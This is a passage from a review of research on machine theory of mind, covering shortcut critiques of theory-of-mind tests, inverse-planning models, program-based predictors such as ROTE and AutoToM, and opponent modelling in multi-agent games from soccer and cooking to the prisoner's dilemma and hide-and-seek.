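The result shows that a goal variable combined with a planner is enough for these tasks. It may not show much more, because the parts of the model match the benchmark almost task by task. Its designers built in preferences, efficiency, the removal of unreachable objects and the rule that keys open locks. The model also receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of video, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report similar results for a version that extracted this description from three-dimensional scenes.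 The 2021 networks had to learn all of this from examples. The comparison therefore supports building in goals to get good predictions from little data, but it leaves open whether a network with more varied training would learn to represent goals by itself.

Later work has not changed this picture much. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) mentions transformers and Bayesian models as the approaches others have tried on the benchmark, and says that AI models often predict that agents will aim for locations. Only the feedforward network clearly did so among the three from 2021. The two cloning networks and the transformer each have fewer than a million parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's far larger video models would perform.

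### Shortcuts and how to exclude them

In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), three of whom had worked on the feeding-task agents, turn the animal researchers' worry into a general criticism of theory-of-mind experiments with neural networks. They use "shortcut" to mean a simple decision rule that earns a high score without the process the researchers intended, as when an image classifier recognises an object by its usual background. Researchers choose tasks that people solve by thinking about minds, but training rewards only the score, so a network may learn a simpler rule if that rule also earns a high score.

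Networks may be able to pass several well-known tests through shortcuts that don't require theory of mind. In the feeding task, a network could rely on the position and orientation of the dominant individual relative to the food, and in ToMnet's false-belief test, on a combination of positions and distances. In games where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, copying the other's last move can earn a high score without predicting what the other intends. When three agents have to cover three landmarks between them, the starting positions may be enough to decide who goes where.

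Aru and colleagues stress that they don't claim the networks used these shortcuts. Their argument shows that success on such a task doesn't establish theory of mind, but leaves open whether a particular network used a shortcut. ToMnet's predictions for agents with different fields of view already count against the simplest shortcut. Aru and colleagues also accept that the argument applies to people. Adults whose attention is occupied rely on heuristics in theory-of-mind tasks too, so a shortcut in a network doesn't prove that it works differently from us.

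They doubt that harder tasks would solve the problem. Some researchers had proposed Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, but a network can exploit statistical regularities there too. They object to training on the test. A child doesn't learn theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne scene, which samples an ability the child acquired elsewhere. They therefore recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks, then looking inside the network for a component that represents the other agent and removing it to see whether performance suffers.

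The experiments on animals and infants suggest that a test excludes a rule only if the rule and the mental state lead to different predictions in the test, and the subject has had no chance to learn the answer beforehand. The preference task meets both conditions for "the agent goes to the same place" and "the agent goes to the nearest object", and the three networks of 2021 failed it. It doesn't meet them for "the agent goes to the object it ended up at last time", so the transformer may have passed by using that rule.

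The goggles test rules out more alternative explanations, because the subject can learn what the barrier does only from its own experience. An observer network such as ToMnet couldn't take this test because it has no viewpoint of its own in the maze, but the feeding-task agents could, since they have a limited view of their own. An experimenter could let the subordinate find out that a certain kind of screen blocks its view, then put such a screen between the dominant and the food for the first time. If the subordinate went for the food, the formula for facing would not explain it.

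Similar doubts apply to language models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which small changes to the wording or set-up of theory-of-mind tasks drastically lowered the models' scores. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) proposes auditing data sets before use. A language model or agent looks for simple rules that would answer the questions, and a statistical check measures whether particular words give the answers away. A data set that fails either check counts as prone to shortcuts. According to the paper, language models find 80% of the simple shortcuts, so a data set that passes may still contain some.

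## Prediction contests between goals, scripts and imitation

The Bayesian model that did so well on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark took its main idea from research on adults, which tested whether a model with goals and a planner reproduces the goals people attribute to a moving figure, and whether simpler cues would do as well. More recent contests compare predictors of the figure's next actions, including models that infer goals, short programs that describe routines, and networks that only imitate past behaviour.

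### Planning in reverse

If you know where a walker wants to go, you can work out a sensible route. Inverse planning works backwards from the route to the destination. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The model computes the right-hand side for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first factor comes from a planner. Each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The second factor is how probable each goal was beforehand. To predict what comes next, the model averages over the possible goals, as the corridor observer did to reach its 0.82. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already used such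 a model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict an agent's actions in new situations and after a change in its surroundings.

In the 2009 study, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. At certain points the film paused, and they rated how likely each goal was. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. One assumes a single fixed goal, another lets the goal change occasionally, and a third allows a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a heuristic that uses only the last move and assumes the dot is heading for whatever it just moved towards.

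The model with changing goals correlated best with people's ratings, at 0.97, but the heuristic reached 0.96. In most films the last move and the whole route point to the same goal, so the model and the heuristic can hardly differ. They do differ when the wall has a gap and the agent walks around the wall anyway. An agent that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Its next few steps fit A and B equally well, so the heuristic rates the two goals about the same, while people rated A nearly twice as likely. In a second experiment, people saw the whole route and then judged the agent's goal at an earlier point. The model's lead grew a little, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.91 for the heuristic. The models without goal changes fell below 0.6.

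A high correlation over many ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about which model is right, because only a few cases distinguish the models. The heuristic is also a weak stand-in for a behavioural rule, because its output is still a goal and it differs from the competing model only in how much of the route it uses.

### The food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, considered beliefs as well as goals. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

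Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find that truck in the far spot. The object of his desire never appears in the film, so no rule about approaching visible objects can name it. The model, called Bayesian theory of mind, gets there by multiplying four factors:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the student sees in it, D is his desires and A is his action. B₀ is his beliefs before he looks, and B₁ is his beliefs afterwards. From right to left, the factors are the observer's starting assumptions, what the student can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his beliefs, and how he acts on his beliefs and desires. He would not have walked past the truck if he had liked Korean food best, or turned back if he had liked Lebanese food best.

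Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 variations of this scene. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compared the full model with a cue-based model and two simplified versions, one assuming that the agent always knows where the trucks are and the other that walking takes no effort. The cue-based model predicts ratings directly from the agent's movements towards and away from each spot, with weights fitted to people's answers. In a further experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for the best open food cart and had to work out where three carts stood. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements on scenes held out from fitting.

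| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue-based model did as well as the full one on beliefs, but it had the advantage of ten fitted weights, and its predictions mostly fell into two clumps. On desires it came last, although the full model's lead there is less impressive than 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "looks behind the building and returns". People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the full model's predictions for individual scenes added nothing once the type was known. Seven values, one per type, would have predicted the ratings as well, though someone would first have had to supply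 them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also left out five scenes in which no rational agent would act as the figure did, which favours a model of rational agents.

The carts are the better test because the question is about the world and doesn't mention anyone's mind. The full model handled it with the same principles, while the cue-based model reached a correlation of only 0.61 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.83), even with 48 newly fitted weights. So people seem to reason from what an agent wants and sees. But these correlations measure agreement with human judgements. Nobody in the food-truck experiments had to predict the student's next step, and a cartoon student has no real favourite to check the model's answer against.

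### Behaviour as a short program

People don't always think about what others want. An observer can predict that someone waiting at a crossing will go when the light turns green without knowing their destination. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tomer Ullman and Ilona Bass in which people often see others as following a script or applying rules mindlessly. The paper introduces a predictor based on this idea, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables).

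ROTE gives a language model the record of what an agent saw and did, and asks it for short Python programs that could have produced this behaviour. It collects 30 of them and weights them by Bayes' rule:

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ), multiplied over all steps i so far

Here λ is a program and h is the record, in which the agent saw oᵢ and did aᵢ at step i. The prior p(λ) is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. Each program names one action per step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally, which allows for slips. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, each wrong action gets 0.02. A program that was right on 18 of 20 steps is then about 2,000 times as probable as one that was right on 16, if their priors are equal. ROTE replaces programs that predict almost nothing correctly. To predict the next action, it runs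 the programs on the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

ROTE is inverse planning with a program in place of the goal. The models of Baker and his co-authors fix the planner and infer only the goal or belief, whereas a ROTE program must include whatever decision-making the agent needs.

ROTE's rival in the contest infers goals and beliefs explicitly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, wanted a version of Bayesian theory of mind that nobody has to build by hand for each new task. A language model picks out the observable facts and suggests which mental variables matter, such as a goal, a belief or an observation. It then proposes a few possible values for each variable. The language model also estimates every probability in the chain, including how likely the agent is to take an action given a goal and a belief. AutoToM combines these estimates by Bayes' rule and scores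 the resulting model by

U = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Uncertainty here means the entropy of the final probabilities. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or looks further back in time. Confidence raises the score, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer still scores high. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several sets of theory-of-mind questions.

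### The scores

Jha and colleagues ran the contest in two environments. Construction is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can move, stay put, or pick up and drop a block. Ten hand-written programs produced 1,000 recordings of 50 steps each. A predictor received the start of a recording and had to predict the next ten actions. The other environment, Partnr, simulates a household where agents run by language models do chores such as tidying away toys. There the predictor had to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use next.

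The contest also included behaviour cloning, the imitation method used by two of the networks tested on the infant films. In Construction this was a recurrent network modelled on ToMnet and trained on 900 of the recordings. In Partnr it was a language model trained further on recorded chores. The last method compared was a plain language model asked directly for the next action.

Jha and colleagues tested three language models that are small by current standards, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. The table gives each method's best result. The last column gives the score from picking an action at random, with all actions equally likely.

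| Behaviour | ROTE | AutoToM | Plain language model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs, next ten actions | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| People, next ten actions | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE came in four versions, which gave its best result more chances to be high, but its simplest version still scored 48%, 30% and 54%. Jha and colleagues report behaviour cloning's accuracy in graphs rather than in the tables of results. ROTE beat behaviour cloning significantly on the hand-written programs (p < 0.001), on people's next ten actions (p < 0.01) and in the household (p < 0.001). This is striking because the behaviour cloning network had been trained on an average of about 90 recordings of each program, while ROTE was given only the start of one. The comparison isn't quite like for like, though, because the network in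 Construction had to learn from images, while ROTE received the positions of everything as text and used a language model already trained on a great deal of code.

AutoToM's scores are harder to interpret. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero in every setting, although guessing would have been right about one time in six in Construction. A poor theory of the agent's goals is unlikely to produce scores of zero, so the method probably failed to give usable answers. With the third model it scored close to chance. One likely reason is that AutoToM has no route planner and relies on the language model to judge how probable "left" is for an agent that wants the green block, which a small language model may do badly. The comparison included no goal model with a proper planner, of the kind that worked on the infant films.

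ROTE has a similar weakness. Only one language model had scored well in the household when asked directly (33%), and ROTE's versions scored between 3% and 11% with that same model. ROTE's success depends on the language model's ability to write programs that run, which is a skill in itself.

### Whether scripts suffice

Jha and colleagues argue that the result supports predicting routines instead of reasoning about beliefs and desires. Two features of the experiment weaken this argument.

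One problem is that the agents in Construction really were scripts. Each of the ten was a finite state machine, a program with a few internal modes and fixed rules for switching between them. ROTE instructed its language model to write programs of this type, so its hypotheses had the right form from the start, as the Bayesian model's did on the infant films. The human data don't fully avoid this problem, because the ten people whose moves ROTE predicted had each received descriptions of the same ten routines and acted them out in their own way.

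Second, some of the scripts contain goals. Six of the ten are patrols, such as moving up and down or clockwise along the wall. The other four head for something. "Transport Green" finds the shortest path to a green block, picks the block up and carries it towards an empty corner. "Pair Blue Blocks" fetches one blue block and takes it to another. A third agent tours the corners by the best route, with a penalty for stepping on a coloured block, which is a small reward function. A program that finds the shortest path to the nearest green block plainly has a goal variable. If you replace "green" with "blue", it heads for the nearest blue block on every grid.

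So a script predicts the patrol agents, which follow scripts, and a program containing a goal can predict the other four agents, which have goals. The errors in the human study fit this division fairly well. Twenty-five people predicted the next five actions of the players in Construction, and ROTE's accuracy on the next step was about as high as theirs. ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines such as moving up until blocked and then down. People did better on "move all pink blocks to the corner", but also on the clockwise patrol, which has no such target. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the people had first seen three other recordings of the same agent and ROTE hadn't.

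The transfer test shows that ROTE does not merely continue a pattern of moves. After watching an agent for 20 steps, ROTE had to predict its next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat all its rivals (p < 0.001). A list of memorised moves would fail in the new grid, but a script such as "follow the wall clockwise" would still work there, as would a goal such as "take the shortest path to a green block". The agents were again the ten hand-written programs.

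The first objection applies to every result except the household one, because nobody wrote the household agents as state machines. They received a chore in words and worked out what to do. ROTE scored 54% against 33% for the plain language model, a real advantage on agents with real tasks. But the contest tested only predictions of the kind of tool, without the object or the room, and only at one step near the end of each recording. An agent that has just picked something up will probably put it down next, whatever it is tidying and wherever it belongs. One program that Jha and colleagues print as an example explores if it can, otherwise picks something up, otherwise puts something down, and contains no chore. If that program is typical, the household result also avoids the second objection, but only because the goal hardly matters to the prediction being tested.

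Jha and colleagues themselves suggest that inverse planning may be better suited to goal-directed agents with a limited view. They base this on a comparison in which ROTE had to write strict state machines for the household agents. Accuracy fell from 54% to 44% with their main language model but rose from 44% to 51% with another, with standard errors of about seven points, so the evidence is mixed.

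### Goals inside programs

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) helps to show what such a contest compares. It proposes that a theory of mind is like a small programming language for reasoning about minds. Its example language, memo, is built around words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", much as Python is built around general words such as "if" and "while". On this view, someone who reasons about a social situation is in effect writing a short program with words like memo's.

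Python can express any computation, including everything a program in memo does. ROTE's possible explanations therefore include planners with goals, and even models of an agent with false beliefs. When ROTE beats AutoToM, a search through all programs has beaten one particular way of reasoning about mental states, which doesn't show that scripts predict better than goals.

The choice of programming language still affects which explanation a method favours. Chandra and colleagues point out that a specialised language makes programs in its own field shorter. One word in memo may replace a whole search routine in Python. ROTE calls for concise programs, and Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs correlated with higher accuracy. A preference for short Python code could therefore make ROTE favour patrols over planners, even for an agent that plans. In memo, the same preference would probably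 favour planners. Both predictors could then do well on simple behaviour while describing the same agent quite differently.

Chandra and colleagues also distinguish a theory from the models that people build with it, as the theory of electromagnetism is distinct from a circuit diagram. The food-truck model combines theory of mind with a campus map and a rule that walls block the view, and a contest always scores the whole combination. AutoToM's low scores in the grid may be due to its estimates of single moves, and the full model's high scores on the carts depend partly on correctly representing what can be seen from where.

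Accuracy can still rule out a predictor that fails whenever the agent's goal matters. It is much less informative when two predictors are equally accurate, because different rewards that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same predictions. Baker et al., Zhang et al. and Jha et al. also chose in advance what kind of quantities their predictors could contain, so their contests can't show whether a network would form a goal variable by itself. The only predictors that learned by imitation were scored on their predictions alone.

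Jha and colleagues raise a more philosophical possibility. Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle treated beliefs as dispositions to act. On that view, a program with the right internal states and the right rules for moving between them is already an account of the agent's beliefs, whatever its variables are called. This would remove most of the contrast between scripts and mental states, though the difference in internal organisation would remain. Anyone can see that difference in a program by reading its code, but a recurrent network trained to imitate has no comparable code to read. Chandra and colleagues treat which representation a neural network implements as a separate line of research that complements their own.

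## Agents that act on their models of other players

A player gains from a better model of another player only when that model leads to a better move, whereas a predictor in a contest gains from every action it predicts correctly. The player can therefore ignore anything about the other player that wouldn't change what it does. But it also has to use its model to choose moves, and some players fail to do this.

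A player needs no model of a co-player whose policy is fixed, because that policy is part of the transition probabilities, as the mathematical arguments showed. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the player can then learn to act well by ordinary trial and error. This reasoning fails if co-players differ from game to game or change their policies during a game, because the same move then has different consequences depending on the co-player's current policy. The player then has to work out whom it is facing. It could sort co-players by what they do or by what they want, and existing designs differ in which of these they provide for.

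### Opponent features in a value network

He et al. started from a Q-network, which estimates the discounted reward a player can expect after taking each available action. They added a second network that receives a summary of the opponent's past behaviour, and both networks contribute to the estimate. In the basic version, the opponent network has no training targets of its own and learns only from the player's rewards.

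The test was a simple version of soccer for two players on a 6 × 9 grid. The opponent was a hand-written program that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The summary held the frequencies of the opponent's moves (towards the player, away from it, towards either goal, or none), its latest move and how often the player had lost the ball to it. The researchers chose these features by hand, and all of them are observable.

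The plain Q-network, which treats the opponent as part of the world, earned an average reward of 0.616 per game late in training, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Joining the opponent network to it raised this to 0.660. Another version, a mixture of experts, earned 0.675. It keeps several separate estimates and combines them with weights w that depend on the opponent's behaviour:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

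Almost all of the gain came from games against the attacker, where the plain network earned 0.811, the joined version 0.875, and a network trained only against attackers 0.897. Against the defender, all three versions earned between 0.48 and 0.50. The plain network had apparently learned a compromise between strategies for the two opponents, and the summary let the player avoid it. Choosing the wrong specialised strategy would have been much worse than the compromise, since a network trained only against defenders lost to attackers on average (−0.272).

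He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict either the opponent's next action or its mode. The mode is the closest thing in this game to a goal, since it determines whether the opponent tries to score or only guards. The joined version earned 0.672 with action targets and 0.669 with mode targets. The mixture of experts earned 0.664 and 0.672, slightly below the 0.675 it earned without either. Mode targets therefore had no consistent advantage over action targets. This isn't surprising with only two modes, because counting the opponent's moves towards each side's goal soon reveals its mode.

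### Searching for the other player's goal

A fairer test needs a game in which the other player's goal matters and is harder to read off. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed three such games along with a method they call Self Other-Modeling. Each agent has one network f, which takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and gives the probability of each action. The agent uses this network in two ways:

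own next move: f(state seen from its own position, own goal, guessed goal)

other's next move: f(state seen from the other's position, guessed goal, own goal)

When the other player moves, the agent checks how probable that move was under its current guess about the player's goal. It then adjusts the guess, usually ten times per step, to make the observed move more probable. The network's weights stay fixed during this search and change only at the end of the episode, by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is inverse planning with the agent's own policy in place of a planner, because the agent searches for the goal that would have made it likely to choose the same move. In the corridor with the red and blue objects, a step towards red would shift the guess towards red, because the agent itself would rarely take that step if its goal were blue.

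Raileanu and colleagues compared this method with an agent that has no model of the other player and with two agents that predict the other player's actions. One predicts the next action with the same network that chooses its own moves. The other follows He and colleagues more closely, using a separate prediction network whose internal state feeds into the policy. A final agent received the other player's true goal, to show how much an agent could gain from knowing it.

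In the coin game, two partners move about an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has a colour that the other can't see, and one colour belongs to nobody. At the end, both receive the same reward, which is the sum of the squares of the number of coins collected in each partner's colour, minus the square of the number collected in the unowned colour. If the pair already has three coins in each partner's colour, one more in either colour adds 7 to the reward (16 − 9), while a first unowned coin subtracts 1. Knowing the partner's colour therefore helps, although a player that can't tell it from the unowned colour still gains on average by picking up a coin of one or the other at random.

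All the agents learned to collect coins of their own colour. The agents that used Self Other-Modeling also collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than coins in neither player's colour. The agents that predicted actions collected equal numbers of these two kinds, even though they predicted their partner's next action correctly about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five actions.

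In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items for its own recipe, but the recipes overlap and the grid holds enough items for only one of them. Agents with Self Other-Modeling won about 75% to 80% of games against each of the three other types, which won 15% to 20%. The agent that knew the true goal beat the Self Other-Modeling agents by a large margin. In the door game, a player can reach its goal only while its partner stands on the matching switch, so at least one player has to work out which door the other wants. Self Other-Modeling had a much smaller lead over the agents that predict actions in this game. Raileanu and colleagues attribute this partly to slower inference. In the coin and recipe games, the agents made 80% of their correct guesses within five steps, but they took longer in the door game. Across the three games, they identified the other player's goal in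 60% to 80% of episodes, counting a guess only if it stayed right until the end.

This is the most direct comparison in game-playing agents between modelling other players' goals and modelling their actions, and modelling goals worked better. But the setup favoured that approach, because the agents knew every possible goal in advance and their design included a place for the other player's goal. Both players had also learned in the same way to pursue the same kinds of goal, so an agent could infer the other's goal well by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way. That method would work poorly with a partner that moves differently or makes different mistakes.

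The action predictors were also not very accurate. A prediction that is right half the time may depend on little more than the direction in which the partner is already walking, so their failure doesn't show that an accurate action predictor would fail to represent the partner's colour. They had memory and saw the same board, so they could have worked out the colour by counting the colours the partner had taken. Predicting the next step evidently either did too little to make them keep such a count or did too little to help their policy use it.

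### Training on others' beliefs and preferences

Instead of inferring mental states from actions, a player can learn from the true values during training. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a layer of explicit beliefs about its surroundings, which it learned from the correct answers. Some agents also predicted the other agents' beliefs, and the accuracy of those predictions became part of their reward:

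r = r_task − λ × (average error in predicting the others' beliefs)

This term is part of the reward, weighted by the constant λ, so it affects where an agent goes as well as what it predicts. The agent is rewarded for being in situations where it can tell what others believe, now and later.

In the test, two green agents and a red adversary move about a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The green agents receive a hint about their distance from the target, while the adversary has to infer the target by watching them. The green agents therefore need to be near the target without revealing it. Without explicit beliefs, the green agents earned 1.89 per episode and the adversary earned −15.3. When every agent had explicit beliefs about its surroundings, the scores were 2.21 and −15.2. When the green agents also earned rewards for predicting others' beliefs, their score rose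 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell to −17.8. When only the adversary earned these rewards, its score rose to −14.0 and the green agents' fell to 1.64.

Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one simple environment, with five training runs per condition and the best settings chosen for each. The more serious gap for comparing models is that no agent earned a reward for predicting the others' actions. Such a reward would also encourage an agent to keep the others in view, and keeping them in view may account for some of the gain.

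*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) combines a planner with a module modelled on ToMnet, the observer trained on behaviour. The module reads a few past episodes and the recent steps of the current one, and learns to predict a teammate's next action, some statistics of its later behaviour, and whether each of its reward weights is positive, negative or zero. The planner uses the module's two embeddings and the agent's own preferences to generate a plan for the whole team, and replans when the world drifts too far from that plan.

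Two agents cook and serve onion soup in a kitchen, earning 20 points for each soup. Sequeira and colleagues defined seven sets of preferences, including those of a cook, a server and a follower that only stays close to its partner. They paired their agent with teammates that had learned to play beside an agent with its preferences. The table gives the average score over episodes of 200 steps. The middle column shows scores when the agent had seen four past episodes with that kind of teammate, and the last column shows scores when it had seen none.

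| What the planner receives | Familiar teammate | Unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither preferences nor embeddings | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Its own preferences | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Its own preferences and the embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

With a familiar teammate, the embeddings raised output from about 0.7 to 1.2 soups per episode, compared with about 2.1 for pairs of agents that had trained together. With an unfamiliar teammate, the embeddings brought no gain, although the abstract presents them as crucial "especially when no prior information is provided". The difference between 12.5 and 14.2 is well within the uncertainty.

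The agent failed with unfamiliar teammates even though the module identified them fairly well. By late in an episode, the average probability the module gave to the teammate's true preferences had risen as high as 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that poor coordination in the early steps carried over into later plans, and that training had never prepared the planner for a teammate without a history. Whatever the cause, a module can come to estimate someone's preferences well without the agent playing any better.

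A model of the teammate wasn't always needed either. When two copies of the same planner worked together, telling each to aim for a high team score produced 34.6 points, while the best version with embeddings scored 24.9. The same method scored only 11.4 with separately trained teammates, presumably because copies of one planner make compatible plans. The experiments also don't separate the effect of predicting goals from that of predicting actions, because the module always learned to predict both and no reported comparison removes either one.

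### Inferring a policy in the prisoner's dilemma

In these designs the researchers decided what the player should model, whereas Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) left it to training in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other player does, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that learn independently by trial and error commonly end up defecting permanently.

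Weis and colleagues at Google trained sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Five probabilities, drawn at random for each fixed opponent, set how likely it was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

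These fixed opponents have no goals. One of them might cooperate more readily after losing than after winning, but only because its policy was drawn at random. The best estimate of such an opponent is a tally like the one for ToMnet's agents without goals, with separate counts for each outcome. If an opponent has cooperated after each of four rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability that it will cooperate after another such round is (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 5/6. A player therefore needs to remember only four pairs of counts and the latest outcome. The best reply is to defect against an opponent that always cooperates and to cooperate against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. An agent trained only against fixed opponents adapted in this way within a single game. It inferred only the opponent's policy, because the opponent had no goals to infer.

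With the mixed opponents, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues trace this to extortion, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the usual game, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One extortionate strategy for this game cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection. Against it, a co-player that always defects ends up with 1 point per round, while one that always cooperates gets about 1.91 and the extorter gets 3.73. So a co-player that adapts to increase its own reward learns to cooperate, even though the extorter gets more.

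The researchers confirmed this in steps. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed opponents, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, both within a game and over the course of training, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

Two changes to the set-up led the agents to defect instead of cooperate. One was to train them only against one another, without the fixed opponents. The other was to give them the fixed opponent's five probabilities at the start of each game, or a flag that marked the other player as a learner. Both players thus did worse when given a perfect model of the co-player than when they had to infer one. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents need a reason to adapt during the game, because an agent that adapts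 can be influenced. The flag may also have led to defection more simply, by letting agents learn separate strategies for fixed opponents and learners. The strategy for learners would then have developed as if the fixed opponents didn't exist.

The cooperation here doesn't come from one agent understanding that the other wants points. Extortion works only on a player that changes its behaviour to earn more. Every learner in the population does this, so training can build that assumption into an agent's weights without any variable that tracks the other player's goal from game to game. Tracking the goal would be useful if a co-player sometimes wanted to lose.

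### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

The fixed opponents that Weis and colleagues used don't have beliefs either. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models against programs that have beliefs, which the researchers could read out exactly. In each round of a 50-round match, a hider and a seeker simultaneously choose one of two hiding places, 0 or 1. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

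The opponents are k-ToM programs, which Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau described in 2014. The number k is the depth of their reasoning about the other player. ToM0 estimates the other player's tendency to choose 0 or 1 from past choices. ToM1 assumes the other player is a ToM0, works out what a ToM0 would by now predict ToM1 will choose, and uses that to predict the other player's choice. ToM2 assumes the other player could be a ToM0 or a ToM1 and keeps a probability for each.

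The same history can lead ToM0 and ToM1 opponents to opposite choices. Suppose the language model is seeking and has mostly looked in place 1, while the opponent has mostly hidden in 0. A ToM0 hider expects the model to look in 1 again, so it hides in 0. A ToM1 hider expects the model to predict another 0 and look there, so it hides in 1.

Such an opponent gives probability b to the model choosing 1, and chooses 1 itself with probability q. A hider with a high b has a low q, because it avoids the place where it expects the seeker. Its belief and next action are therefore closely tied, and a player could use either to try to win the next round. But b is not a sufficient statistic for later rounds. Xie and colleagues constructed states of a higher-order opponent that gave the same probability but changed differently after the next round. Describing the full state of a ToM2 player takes 37 numbers.

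The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions, each labelled with the best reply to what the opponent then did. Against ToM2, the average match score of a version that answered with an action alone rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as seeker (from about 36% of rounds won to 52%) and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider (from about 36% to 49%). On average, a player that tosses a fair coin wins half its rounds and scores 0 against any opponent. Before the tuning, ToM2 must have been exploiting patterns in the model's choices, and afterwards the model did about as well as a coin. Becoming harder to predict would be enough to produce this improvement, without any better model of the opponent.

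Xie and colleagues checked this with a second fine-tuned version, which gives its view of the opponent before choosing and had also improved in both roles. They asked it for b and q on recorded games, and later put similar questions to differently trained versions and to the larger model GPT-5.4. The table gives mean squared errors (lower is better). Rows from different tests used different games and ways of asking, so the relevant comparison is the one in the last column.

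| Model | Quantity | Error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned on play | q | 0.131 | 0.168 before tuning, 0.052 for always answering 0.5 |
| Qwen, tuned on play | b | 0.0161 | 0.0105 for always answering 0.5 |
| Qwen, tuned on true values of q, told the opponent's type and settings | q | 0.0099 | 0.0812 before tuning, 0.0587 for always answering 0.5 |
| The same model on new games, not told | q | 0.0518 | 0.0121 when told |
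| Qwen, tuned further with these details missing from half the examples, not told | q | 0.0337 | 0.0493 after equal tuning with the details always present |
| GPT-5.4, history only | b | 0.0272 | 0.0126 for always answering 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, given the true b | q | 0.0148 | 0.0432 when given its own estimate of b |

The version tuned on play reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of 0.5. That guess is hard to beat because its mean squared error was only 0.0105, which means that the true beliefs were typically about 0.1 away from 0.5. Still, a model that had grasped the opponent's beliefs should beat it, and none of the models tested did. The test covered only six matches of ten rounds, and the model was asked about beliefs in a different format from the one it plays in, so its answers may not reflect everything it had learned.

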